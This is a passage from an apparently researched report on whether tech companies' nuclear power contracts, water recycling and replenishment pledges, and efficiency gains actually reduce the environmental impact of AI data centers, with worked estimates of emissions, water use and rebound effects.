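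There is a strong case that Crane is additional, because the reactor had been shut for five years and its owner announced the restart together with the contract that pays for it. If Crane's output replaces gas power at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it will avoid about 2.7 million tonnes a year. But electricity demand has risen sharply since 2024, and Constellation might eventually have reopened the plant for another buyer. In that case, Microsoft's contract brought the clean power forward by some years, which is a smaller benefit than the full 20 years of output.

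### Duane Arnold, Palisades and the supply of closed reactors

Google has a similar contract in Iowa. In October 2025 it agreed to buy power for 25 years from Duane Arnold, the state's only nuclear plant, which NextEra Energy plans to reopen. The plant will have a capacity of 615 megawatts, 14 more than before, and most of its output will go to Google, according to *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (Stan, 2026). At a 93 percent capacity factor, it would produce about 5 terawatt-hours a year.

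The Duane Arnold restart is about a year and a half behind Crane. The Iowa Utilities Commission authorized it in June 2026, and the federal government finalized a loan of up to $1.9 billion in September, as World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026) reports. NextEra still needs the NRC's approval and expects to restart the plant around the end of 2028 or in early 2029.

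Duane Arnold was due to close in October 2020 because its power cost too much, but a windstorm damaged it that August and it never reopened. Replacing it with cheaper sources, including wind, was expected to save Iowa customers $300 million, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report. Federal officials now say restarting it will reduce electricity costs, but Stan points out that they haven't explained how it would lower them for households.

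Holtec is reopening a third closed plant, Palisades in Michigan, without any publicly known data center contract. Palisades shut in 2022. Holtec bought it and began to dismantle it, but had done nothing irreversible when Michigan officials encouraged it to reopen the plant instead. The state provided funding, and the federal government provided a $1.5 billion loan. Public money can revive a reactor without a technology company, which weakens the claim that Crane and Duane Arnold could not have reopened without one. However, neither plant had an announced restart plan before a buyer for its power appeared.

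None of the three was generating power by mid-October 2026, and ABC News knew of no commercial reactor anywhere that had generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compares the task to restarting a car that has sat idle for a few years, though a reactor is much more complicated. The owner has to rehire and retrain workers, bring maintenance up to date, secure fuel and regain a license. Allen considers this relatively straightforward, and quicker and cheaper than building a large new reactor.

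Even if all three restarts succeed, they will add only 2.25 gigawatts. At a 93 percent capacity factor, the reactors would generate about 18 terawatt-hours a year, less than 3 percent of what the Berkeley laboratory expects American data centers to use in 2030. Few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart.

### Uprates at running plants

Engineers can raise a running plant's output by replacing turbines or steam generators and modernizing its control systems. This upgrade, called an uprate, usually takes less time than building a new plant because the site, workers and grid connection are already there.

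Constellation signed two large contracts of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Google's, announced in October, runs for 20 years and supports 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). The first of these uprates should be ready by 2028. Amazon's, signed days earlier, supports about 190 megawatts of uprates at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, due between 2030 and 2032. Together, the two sets of uprates would produce nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, more than Crane.

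Both companies are also buying a lot of power that the plants already produce. Google signed a separate 15-year agreement for 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants on the PJM grid. Amazon's contract totals 690 megawatts, according to Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Clean Energy Center* page. Smaller uprates accompany contracts at two Illinois plants, with Meta at Clinton (Constellation, 2025) and with the retailer Walmart at Dresden.

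| Buyer and source | Total power (megawatts) | From uprates (megawatts) | Share from uprates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Constellation plants in PJM (two agreements) | 3,590 | 890 | 25% |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 190 | 28% |
| Walmart, Dresden | 176 | 30 | 17% |
| Meta, Clinton | 1,121 | 30 | 3% |

An uprate clearly adds generation, because the plant could not have produced that power before. It's less clear how many of these uprates needed the contracts. Power prices have risen, and ABC News reports that the Trump administration is lending billions of dollars for such upgrades, so plant owners have other reasons to do the work. Long contracts matter more for expensive upgrades like these. Constellation plans to invest more than $4.3 billion in the uprates that Google is supporting, or at least $4.8 million per megawatt, compared with about $1.9 million per megawatt at Crane.

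Amazon's deal looks even more expensive. Heatmap's *Amazon Joins Other Hyperscalers in Saving Existing Nuclear* (2026) puts the investment at more than $3 billion, which would be nearly $16 million per megawatt if it all paid for the uprate. Much of it more likely pays to keep the whole plant running longer, so the deal's value depends largely on whether Calvert Cliffs would otherwise have closed.

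### How buying existing power affects other customers

On the example grid, other customers used 10,000 megawatts before the data center arrived, 40 percent of it nuclear. The data center then buys 1,000 of the 4,000 nuclear megawatts from a plant that would have run anyway. Gas plants replace that power for the other customers, raising the gas share of their supply from 60 to 70 percent. The data center reports no emissions from its electricity, although its demand adds 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, with gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If the other customers keep reporting the old grid average, both they and the data center count the same 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power.

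The contract has shifted clean power from one group of customers to another. The data center's demand causes the extra gas use, and the contract determines only who can claim the nuclear power.

Several large deals raise this problem. Amazon agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. Oracle, which is developing a data center in Wisconsin, wants to subscribe to part of the output of the state's Point Beach plant, whose two reactors opened in 1970 and 1973. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed contracts for about 920 megawatts of nuclear power, about 890 of which came from existing generation, according to the American Nuclear Society.

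Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, defends such purchases by arguing that the industry can't wait for a new power plant before it connects each data center. He told investors that existing plants will therefore be the "bedrock" of the early data economy. But if data centers connect before new plants open, existing plants must generate more electricity. Those with spare capacity are mostly fossil-fueled, since nuclear plants already run nearly all the time.

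Constellation has since begun to offer a partial remedy. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) describes contracts that combine existing nuclear output with new batteries, new generation and demand response (paying customers to use less when the grid is short of power). These additions could keep the grid reliable as data centers connect, but their effect on emissions depends on how the new power is generated and when the batteries charge.

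### Whether the contracts prevent closures

Supporters of these purchases reply that nuclear plants need revenue to stay open. When Meta signed its contract at Clinton, Dominguez said that supporting existing plants is "just as impactful as finding new sources of energy". His claim holds in the example grid, provided the plant would otherwise have closed.

Clinton is the best evidence of that. After years of losses, its owner planned to close it in 2017, but it stayed open because Illinois created a subsidy paid for by electricity customers. The subsidy ends in mid-2027, just as Meta's 20-year contract begins. When the NRC renewed the licenses for Clinton and Dresden, Constellation warned that each plant's operation still depends on its finances.

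Constellation also cites an analysis by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, which found that closing Clinton would raise emissions by more than 34 million tonnes over 20 years. That is about 0.19 tonnes for each megawatt-hour the plant would produce, less than half the rate for gas power in the example above. Brattle presumably expected cleaner sources to replace part of Clinton's output, so its estimate isn't inflated by assuming that gas would replace all of it.

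But the estimate covers only the cost of a closure, not its likelihood. Clinton nearly closed in 2017, when electricity demand was flat and power was cheap. By 2025, technology companies were competing for nuclear power and, as ABC News reports, paying a premium for it. If Meta had not signed, another buyer might have. Since 2024, plant owners have also been able to claim a federal tax credit that supports their revenue when prices are low. Meta's contract probably made Clinton's future more secure, but the conditions that had almost closed the plant no longer applied.

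The evidence is weaker for other deals. Calvert Cliffs is licensed until 2034 and 2036, so a contract that helps it win a 20-year extension may avoid emissions in the late 2030s and beyond, though nobody knows how clean the grid will be by then. Until then, the 500 megawatts of existing power that Amazon is buying would probably have been generated anyway. Talen Energy, Susquehanna's owner, had not announced any plan to close the plant when it signed with Amazon. Constellation says the 2,700-megawatt Google agreement keeps existing plants economically viable, but it has not named any that would have closed without it.

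At Point Beach, Oracle argues instead that it would absorb about $300 million of the plant's rising costs and so protect more than a million Wisconsin utility customers. If state regulators approve the deal, that may well help with bills, but it isn't evidence that the plant was about to close. Regulated utilities can usually recover a plant's costs from their customers, which makes closure less likely and the saving to customers more plausible.

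Demand from data centers as a whole has made nuclear plants more profitable and probably kept some open, even if no single contract was necessary. The same demand is also a reason utilities burn more gas. A company that takes credit for the reactors it helped keep open should also count the emissions from the extra demand.

### New reactors and the gas plants that come first

An order for a new reactor has the clearest claim to additionality if the reactor gets built, but it also takes the longest to deliver power. Technology companies have mostly backed small modular reactors, which factories would produce in parts for assembly on site. Amazon owns a stake in X-energy, Google has a development agreement with Kairos Power, and Meta has invested in Oklo and TerraPower. *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes* (Castilho, 2026) reports that nobody had deployed such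 a reactor commercially in the United States as of August 2026, and that some experts suspected the technology was benefiting mainly from public relations.

Google's project is among the most advanced. Kairos is building Hermes 2, a demonstration plant in Tennessee that should supply up to 50 megawatts from 2030. The plant has a site and a binding contract with the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public utility that serves Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. Google's wider agreement with Kairos allows for up to 500 megawatts by 2035.

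These are small amounts. At a 93 percent capacity factor, which is generous for a first-of-its-kind plant, Hermes 2 would produce about 0.4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1 percent of what American data centers may use in 2030. The full 500 megawatts would produce about 4 terawatt-hours, roughly 2 percent of what those data centers used in 2024.

Smaller companies promise earlier dates. In June and July 2026, four developers started self-sustaining nuclear reactions in test reactors. One of them, Valar Atomics, then ran some Nvidia computing hardware on its reactor's power, though the reactor was producing only about 10 kilowatts of heat. Aalo Atomics, another of the four, wants to supply 10 megawatts to a data center in 2027 but has not named a customer. Data Center Frontier notes that these companies have not yet shown that their reactors can run at full power for years at a competitive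 cost.

Large reactors could make more of a difference. In June 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally offered up to $17.5 billion in loans to buy parts for ten Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, a design already in use. Together they would produce about 90 terawatt-hours a year. No data center company has publicly signed up as a customer. The last two AP1000s built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

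Gas supplies the power in the meantime. The gas plants that the International Energy Agency expects at data center sites by 2030 would have at least 300 times the capacity of Hermes 2. The federal government has endorsed using gas first at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where a proposed 1-gigawatt data center would start with natural gas "bridging to nuclear energy". The project has no named reactor design or construction schedule, and its gas plants could keep running for decades.

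### The dispute over safety, waste and delay

Some environmental groups reject nuclear power or distrust the way the government promotes it, so they are unlikely to accept a nuclear contract as an answer to their complaints about AI. Other groups support nuclear power because it emits almost no carbon. They disagreed about this decades before the AI boom, and the restarts have revived the dispute.

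Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that public money for the restarts should go toward fixing safety risks. Most American reactors date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, but climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman accepts that the owners could make the plants fit to run with a sufficient safety standard and enough spending, but he told ABC News that this isn't happening. The windstorm that damaged Duane Arnold supports his concern, although it caused no nuclear accident.

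Environmentalists who favor nuclear power, such as those at the Breakthrough Institute and the Clean Air Task Force, point out that air pollution from coal and gas kills many more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. When New York's Indian Point plant closed in 2021, gas plants replaced most of its output. This comparison is a good argument against closing existing reactors, but it doesn't address Lyman's call for safer restarts.

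Waste is a longer-lasting problem, because spent fuel remains radioactive for many thousands of years and the United States has no permanent repository for it. Plants store it on site in pools and steel-and-concrete casks, and a restarted reactor adds to that stock. Supporters reply that the quantity is small, about 20 tonnes a year for a reactor of Crane's size, and that the casks contain it, whereas fossil plants release their waste into the air. The casks have a good safety record, but they are temporary, and Congress has not settled on a permanent solution.

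Critics of new reactors argue that wind, solar and batteries can cut emissions sooner and more cheaply. Vogtle supports this argument, as does the gas-first plan at Savannah River, but it applies much less to uprates and restarts, which reuse existing plants. Supporters of nuclear power add that a grid also needs clean power when the weather is unfavorable for wind and solar, and the studies of hourly matching found the same. *Big Tech's Plans for AI Are Bringing Nuclear Power Back* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion article on New England, objects more broadly that governors are embracing nuclear power to make way for data centers and disregarding hard-won environmental gains. Building reactors faster or making them safer would not answer this objection, because the article also opposes the data centers.

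## Water recycling, closed-loop cooling and replenishment pledges

Clean-power contracts don't reduce a data center's need for cooling. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to be moved outdoors to keep the chips from failing. A data center can use less electricity for cooling if it uses more water. Companies promise to use less water, to switch to other sources, such as recycled water, or to pay for projects that return water elsewhere.

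### How a data center sheds heat

Evaporative cooling usually needs the least electricity. Turning a liter of water into vapor absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a system that relied on evaporation alone would consume about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. For a 100-megawatt data center, that is 3.6 million liters (about 950,000 gallons) a day. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles through moving air, some of it evaporates, and the rest returns cooler. Because minerals build up in the remaining water, operators regularly drain some to the sewer and top up the tower, so a site withdraws more water than it consumes.

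Dry cooling uses air instead. In mild weather, fans can push outside air through the building. In hot weather, chillers pump the heat outdoors with compressors, much as a home air conditioner does, and the compressors need power. Many sites mix the methods. According to Latitude Media, Amazon evaporates water for less than 10 percent of the year and has confirmed that its buildings can run at 85 degrees Fahrenheit, which reduces the number of days that need evaporative cooling.

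In a closed loop, liquid circulates through sealed pipes and carries heat away from the chips. Operators fill the loop during construction and then reuse the same liquid, but other equipment must still get rid of the heat. A site that uses a dry chiller for this needs almost no cooling water, while one that uses a cooling tower still evaporates water. Microsoft's closed-loop design, introduced in 2024, uses chillers without evaporation, and the company expects it to save more than 125 million liters of water a year per data center, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026).

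Climate affects a data center's water use as much as design does. In fiscal 2025, Microsoft's data centers in Dublin used more electricity than those in Phoenix but withdrew 18 million liters of water, compared with Phoenix's 981 million.

### One site with and without evaporation

The Phoenix data centers used 954 gigawatt-hours of electricity that year. If they matched Microsoft as a whole, they consumed 62 percent of the water they withdrew. Google says that in many places water cooling reduces a data center's energy use by about 10 percent compared with air cooling. At that rate, the Phoenix sites would need about 954 ÷ 0.9 = 1,060 gigawatt-hours without evaporation.

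Power plants consume water to generate that electricity, but estimates of how much vary. The Berkeley laboratory's national total for 2023 works out to about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. If indirect use is only three times direct use, as in the Harvard analysis, the figure is closer to 1.1 liters.

| Phoenix, one year | With evaporation | Without evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (gigawatt-hours) | 954 | 1,060 |
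| Water consumed on site (million liters) | 600 | About 0 |
| Water consumed at power plants, low estimate | 1,050 | 1,170 |
| Water consumed at power plants, high estimate | 4,290 | 4,770 |
| Total water consumed, low estimate | 1,650 | 1,170 |
| Total water consumed, high estimate | 4,890 | 4,770 |

Dry cooling cuts total water consumption by 29 percent under the low estimate but by only about 2 percent under the high one. The local benefit is more certain, because Phoenix keeps the 600 million liters while the extra consumption may happen at power plants far away. If gas plants supply the extra 106 gigawatt-hours at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emissions rise by about 42,000 tonnes a year. Wind or solar plants would supply the extra electricity with almost no water use or emissions.

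These figures are rough because Arizona's power plants differ from the national average and chillers use more electricity in desert heat, so the penalty there could well exceed 10 percent. Evaporative cooling also saves the most electricity on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is under the most strain and a town's water system has the least to spare. The choice of cooling therefore partly determines whether the electric or water utility has to meet the peak demand.

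New equipment is easing the trade-off. Liquid piped directly to a chip can cool it even when fairly warm, and coolant that is warmer than the outdoor air can release its heat without a compressor. Microsoft's latest design sends colder liquid only to the hottest equipment. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, which covers its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that chip-level cooling cuts the energy used for mechanical cooling by up to half at peak times, with no increase in water use per megawatt.

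### Four different promises

Companies use words such as "recycled" and "water positive" for promises that have little in common.

The first promise is to cool with treated wastewater. A company keeps it if a treatment plant and a pipeline deliver the water and the data center therefore takes less drinking water. The site may still evaporate as much water as before. Amazon used treated wastewater at 26 data centers in 2025, which saved 849 million liters of drinking water, equal to 9 percent of its data centers' withdrawals. It has contracts to supply 130 data centers with treated wastewater. Local rules can prevent this kind of cooling. Hong Kong, for example, used to allow only fresh water in cooling towers.

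Wastewater may also already have a use. Cities often release it into rivers that farms, wildlife and other towns depend on, or let it soak into aquifers. The Palo Verde nuclear plant, west of Phoenix, uses wastewater for cooling. A data center that evaporates wastewater spares the drinking supply but leaves less for whoever was already using the wastewater. Other users lose least where it would otherwise run into the sea or a very large river.

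Companies also promise to reuse cooling water. A sealed loop with a dry chiller can nearly eliminate cooling water use, but it needs more electricity. Cooling towers lose water to evaporation, so reuse recovers only the water that would have gone down the drain. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a utility that the company and the city of Quincy, Washington, built to treat cooling water and return it to the data centers. The region is dry and has little groundwater. The utility protects the local aquifer, and 74 percent of the sites' water is now non-potable. But the Quincy sites still withdrew 1,292 million liters in fiscal 2025, more than any other location where Microsoft owns data centers.

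A company can also promise to use less water for the same work. The usual measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water used for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. Amazon reports 0.12 and Microsoft 0.27, while Water Technology's *Amazon reports industry-leading data center water efficiency* gives an industry average of 0.84. WUE doesn't measure how much computing the electricity produced, how much water the company used in total, or whether the water came from a dry place.

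Under replenishment, the fourth promise, the company pays for a project such as repairing a town's leaking pipes, and specialists estimate how much water the project saves or returns. The data center itself does not change. The promise holds only if the project adds water that the area would not otherwise have had, where and when the data center takes it, for as long as the data center runs. The additionality problem arises again, because a town might have repaired its pipes anyway.

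The accounting also treats very different benefits as equal. Meta's *Our approach to water restoration* counts 37.3 million gallons a year from planting 70,000 trees on land burned by California wildfires, mainly because vegetation reduces runoff and erosion. This may help the watershed, but it doesn't add that much water to a reservoir. Benefits expire, typically after about 10 years for natural projects and 10 to 20 years for infrastructure.

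### Why the river basin matters

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Water stays in its basin, the land that drains into one river or lake, unless somebody builds a canal or pipeline to move it. A surplus in one basin therefore can't refill a well in another. Microsoft's site figures for fiscal 2025 show how much a global total can hide:

| Location | Withdrawn (million liters) | Replenished (million liters) |
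|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 981 | 2,675 |
| Querétaro, Mexico | 19 | 1,119 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 420 | 922 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,292 | 833 |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 264 | 122 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 362 | 0 |

Microsoft lists 29 locations where it owns data centers, and replenishment exceeded withdrawals in four of them: the first three in the table and Madrid. Together, the 29 locations received about 6.2 billion of the 14.3 billion liters that Microsoft replenished worldwide. The company points out that some places with plenty of water don't need replenishment, but it treats Boydton as a priority and expects projects there to deliver water by 2030.

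In January 2026, Microsoft promised American communities that it would return more water than it uses within the same water district. This promise is much harder to keep than the global one, and more useful to the people who live near the sites. In fiscal 2025, which ended before the pledge, Microsoft returned more water than it used at only two of its 11 American locations, and it had not yet returned any at six.

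Even a rule that replenishment projects must be local depends on how large an area counts as local. Meta requires a physical connection between each project and the water its sites use. One project it credits to its data center in Mesa, Arizona, is on the Green River in Wyoming, hundreds of miles upstream in the Colorado River basin. Canals bring Colorado River water to the Phoenix area, so the two are physically connected, but many other users can take the water along the way.

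### What the companies report

Microsoft has cut the water its own data centers use per kilowatt-hour (WUE) by 25 percent since 2022, against a goal of 40 percent by 2030. In fiscal 2025, for the first time, it returned more water worldwide (14.3 billion liters) than it withdrew (13.3 billion). It now measures replenishment against withdrawals rather than consumption, which is a stricter standard. But its withdrawals rose 14 percent that year and its consumption rose 22 percent, to 8.2 billion liters, so replenishment exceeded withdrawals only because it grew faster than water use.

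Google's water consumption rose 34 percent in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion liters), more than double the 2021 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons, or 78 percent of its freshwater consumption. Google has pledged to replenish 120 percent, Trellis reports. It expects its current projects to provide more than 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, which it describes as more than double its 2024 consumption. If consumption kept growing by 34 percent a year, it would pass 19 billion gallons in 2027.

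Google also promises to use air cooling or recycled water at new sites where the local water source is at high risk. This helps a dry town more than replenishment does, because the data center never draws the fresh water. In Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake, Google is building an air-cooled data center, according to PPC Land.

In June 2026, Amazon published its data centers' total water withdrawals for the first time, reporting 9.4 billion liters (2.5 billion gallons) for 2025. Withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates fell by 2 percent, Trellis reports. Amazon says its replenishment projects also returned 9.4 billion liters, but that it is only 75 percent of the way to its 2030 goal of returning more water than it uses, presumably because its method does not credit every liter.

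Meta aims by 2030 to restore twice as much water as it consumes in areas of high water stress, and as much as it consumes in areas of medium stress. It has no target for other areas. Its projects restored 2.9 billion gallons (11 billion liters) in 2025, up from 1.6 billion gallons in 2024, according to Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* and its newer figures. Focusing on the most water-stressed areas makes more sense than pursuing a single global total.

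### xAI's recycling plant in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI promised Memphis, Tennessee, a plant that would clean municipal wastewater to cool the company's Colossus data center. The plant was supposed to be finished in 2025 and treat 13 million gallons a day, more than Colossus needed, according to Wastewater Digest's *Elon Musk's xAI taps CERAFILTEC for water reuse project* (2025). A nearby gas power plant would also use some of the water. Gresham Smith, the engineering firm that designed the wastewater plant, says it would spare the Memphis Sand Aquifer, the city's source of drinking water, about 5 billion gallons a year. That estimate assumes the plant runs at full capacity every day and all of its output replaces water from the aquifer.

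Construction of the recycling plant began in October 2025 but stopped within months. In April 2026 xAI said it was prioritizing "other more immediate projects at the site", ConstructConnect reports. Musk said the company had to finish and stabilize Colossus 2, its next data center, before building the plant. Hardiman reports in *Elon Musk gives timeline on water recycling plant* that xAI was cooling Colossus with drinking water in the meantime.

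After meeting the mayor, xAI committed to resume construction of the water plant by the first quarter of 2027, Wastewater Digest reports. Even if xAI meets that date, the plant would open more than a year late. The $80 million project was cheap by the standards of AI data centers, so money is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. xAI gave new computing priority over the plant.

### Improving ratios and growing totals

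Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, object to how companies and the European Union use water usage effectiveness (WUE) and power usage effectiveness (PUE). WUE divides a site's water use, and PUE its total electricity use, by the electricity its computers use, so both can improve while total consumption grows. Improving one can also worsen the other, since evaporative cooling usually improves PUE and worsens WUE. The researchers want operators to disclose these trade-offs and to judge efficiency gains against local water stress. They also argue that operators must keep refitting and enlarging their data centers to maintain good scores, but they support this with a hypothetical example rather than measurements, so it is weaker than their point about ratios.

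Company data bear out the basic point, with one exception. Microsoft's water consumption per kilowatt-hour of electricity fell by 25 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2025, but its electricity use doubled:

2.04 × 0.75 = 1.53

Its total consumption therefore rose 53 percent. Google's water consumption rose almost as fast as its electricity use in 2025. Amazon is the exception, because its WUE improved 20 percent in a year, enough to offset growth at the sites it owns. Free air cooling has so far let it grow without using more water, but further savings will shrink as its WUE approaches zero.

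Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for AWS in the Americas, told Latitude Media that efficiency is the best metric and that total volumes are "just big numbers". Efficiency is the better way to compare two designs, but a town deciding whether it can supply a data center needs to know the center's total and peak water use.

Defenders of the industry reply that even the totals are small. In *Data Centers Are Easier on the Environment Than You Might Think*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng writes that American golf courses use about 500 billion gallons a year. That is roughly 30 times what US data centers consume directly and, by Ng's estimate, about three times their total with power generation included. American irrigation uses far more than either, at over 100 billion gallons a day. These comparisons are a good answer to the fear that AI will drain the country's water. But Ng accepts that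 data centers may exceed 10 percent of water use in some communities, and that those places need to plan for it.

Both sides therefore largely agree that local scarcity matters, and companies differ widely in their exposure to it. Half of Microsoft's withdrawals in fiscal 2025 came from areas of high or extremely high water stress, compared with 22 percent at Amazon's owned and leased data centers. Some dry cities no longer rely on company pledges. Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale, all in Arizona, have capped industrial water use and require developers to secure additional supplies, according to Quartz (2026).

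## When efficiency saves energy and when it raises total use

The gap between efficiency gains and growth in total use is even wider for electricity than for water. Google's engineers found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. A year earlier, the figure was 33 times as high. Yet Google's total electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025, to roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios.

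### What Google measured

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, added up the electricity used by AI chips, their host computers, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and cooling and other overhead, then divided the total by the number of prompts. This method is broader than most. Counting only the AI chips at Google's most efficient sites would have given 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. The broader figure still excludes training, and because it is a median, it reveals little about the longest requests, which can use far more energy than a typical one.

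The median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold over the same year, and its carbon footprint fell 44-fold. Emissions per unit of energy therefore fell by about a quarter (33 ÷ 44 = 0.75), so nearly all of the improvement came from using less energy.

Google's data centers used 11.8 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That is enough electricity for about 49 trillion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each, or 16 a day for every person on Earth. Most of the growth must therefore have come from other uses, probably training, longer requests, other AI products and the computing that Google sells to other companies.

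Google estimates that better hardware, better software and clean power purchases together avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that its carbon footprint would otherwise have been five times as large (Brandt 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). The estimate compares actual emissions with a scenario in which Google took none of these measures. If Google would have done much less computing in that scenario, because each unit would have needed several times as much energy and hardware, then efficiency avoided far fewer emissions than the estimate implies.

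### Jevons and the kinds of rebound

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons explained why Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. An engine that needed less coal for the same work made steam power cheaper, so factory owners used engines for jobs that had not been worth the fuel before. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) reproduces the passage in which Jevons called the idea that efficiency would reduce coal use "wholly a confusion of ideas" and wrote that "the very contrary is the truth".

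Economists measure the rebound effect as the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

If new chips are expected to save 50 megawatt-hours but save only 30 because people use them more, the rebound is 40 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total energy use rises, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox.

Many writers use "Jevons paradox" for any rebound at all, so readers can mistake evidence of a small rebound for evidence of backfire. *Expert Assessment* (2025), for example, treats "Jevons paradox" and "rebound" as synonyms and calls the effect one of the most empirically supported mechanisms of environmental risk from AI. Rebound is common, but backfire is disputed. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Jevons and some later economists thought backfire inevitable, while others deny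 that it happens.

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) distinguishes rebounds by where the extra consumption occurs. In a direct rebound, a product becomes cheaper and people use more of it, as when a company automates more tasks because AI costs less. In an indirect rebound, people spend the savings on something else, as when a driver buys a more fuel-efficient car and spends the fuel savings on a flight. An economy-wide rebound occurs when an innovation changes what whole industries produce, as steam power and electricity did and AI may do. Economists find economy-wide rebounds the hardest to estimate, and most evidence about AI concerns direct rebounds.

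### How large the direct rebound should be

The size of a direct rebound depends mainly on s, the share of the price of computing that falls with the efficiency gain, and η, the price elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose an improvement cuts the energy per computation by 1 percent. If sellers pass the saving on, the price falls by s percent and use rises by s × η percent. Total energy use then falls by about 1 − s × η percent instead of the full 1 percent, so:

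rebound ≈ s × η

Backfire requires s × η to be greater than 1, so it needs elastic demand, which usually means an elasticity above 1. Some direct rebound occurs whenever demand responds to a lower price, so *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) is too strict in making elastic demand a condition for any direct rebound.

Assume that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of AI computing, with chips, buildings and staff accounting for most of the rest, and that the elasticity is 1.1. A new chip costs the same as the old one but halves the energy per computation:

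price: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 of the old price

use: 0.95^(−1.1) ≈ 1.06 times the old use

energy: 0.5 × 1.06 ≈ 0.53 of the old total

Energy use falls by about 47 percent, close to the 50 percent that an engineer would expect.

Now suppose that a better algorithm gets the same answer in half the computing time. It halves the need for chips, buildings and cooling as well as electricity, so the whole cost falls by half:

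price: 0.5 of the old price

use: 0.5^(−1.1) ≈ 2.14 times the old use

energy: 0.5 × 2.14 ≈ 1.07 times the old total

Energy use rises by about 7 percent. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so it gives rebounds of 11 and 110 percent for these two cases, while the exact figures are 6 and 114 percent.

The elasticity matters a great deal for the algorithm and very little for the chip:

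| Elasticity | Change in energy use when only energy per computation halves | Change in energy use when the whole cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −49% | −29% |
| 0.8 | −48% | −13% |
| 1.1 | −47% | +7% |
| 2.0 | −45% | +100% |

Improvements to cooling and power supply can save energy even after rebound. Brandt gives Google's PUE as 1.09, compared with an industry average of 1.54. A data center that moved from the average to Google's level would cut its electricity use by 29 percent before any rebound and by about 27 percent after it. So critics who dismiss every efficiency gain as self-defeating are wrong about this kind. But Google has little left to gain, since eliminating its remaining overhead would save only 8 percent of its electricity.

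Elsworth and colleagues credit software improvements for much of the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. These improvements resemble the algorithm, so the gains companies are proudest of are also the most likely to increase total energy use.

In another example, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by about 80 percent in July 2026. The company attributed the cut to more efficient serving systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped find calculations that Luna's systems could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, so that chips were idle for less time.

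If energy per answer also fell by 80 percent, Luna's total energy use would rise by about 17 percent at an elasticity of 1.1. But Axios notes that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices, so part of the cut may have come out of its profit margin, and that part would encourage extra use without saving any energy. If energy per answer fell only by half, the same price cut would almost triple Luna's energy use.

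### What the formula omits

The formula assumes that only the product's price changes, but AI products themselves change constantly. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that cheaper computing has spread AI through society, and some of that spread comes from uses that didn't exist at the old price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* promotes lower prices on similar grounds, listing large-scale document analysis and the sorting of customer messages among the jobs they can make economical. An elasticity estimated from existing customers over a few weeks would miss most of these new uses.

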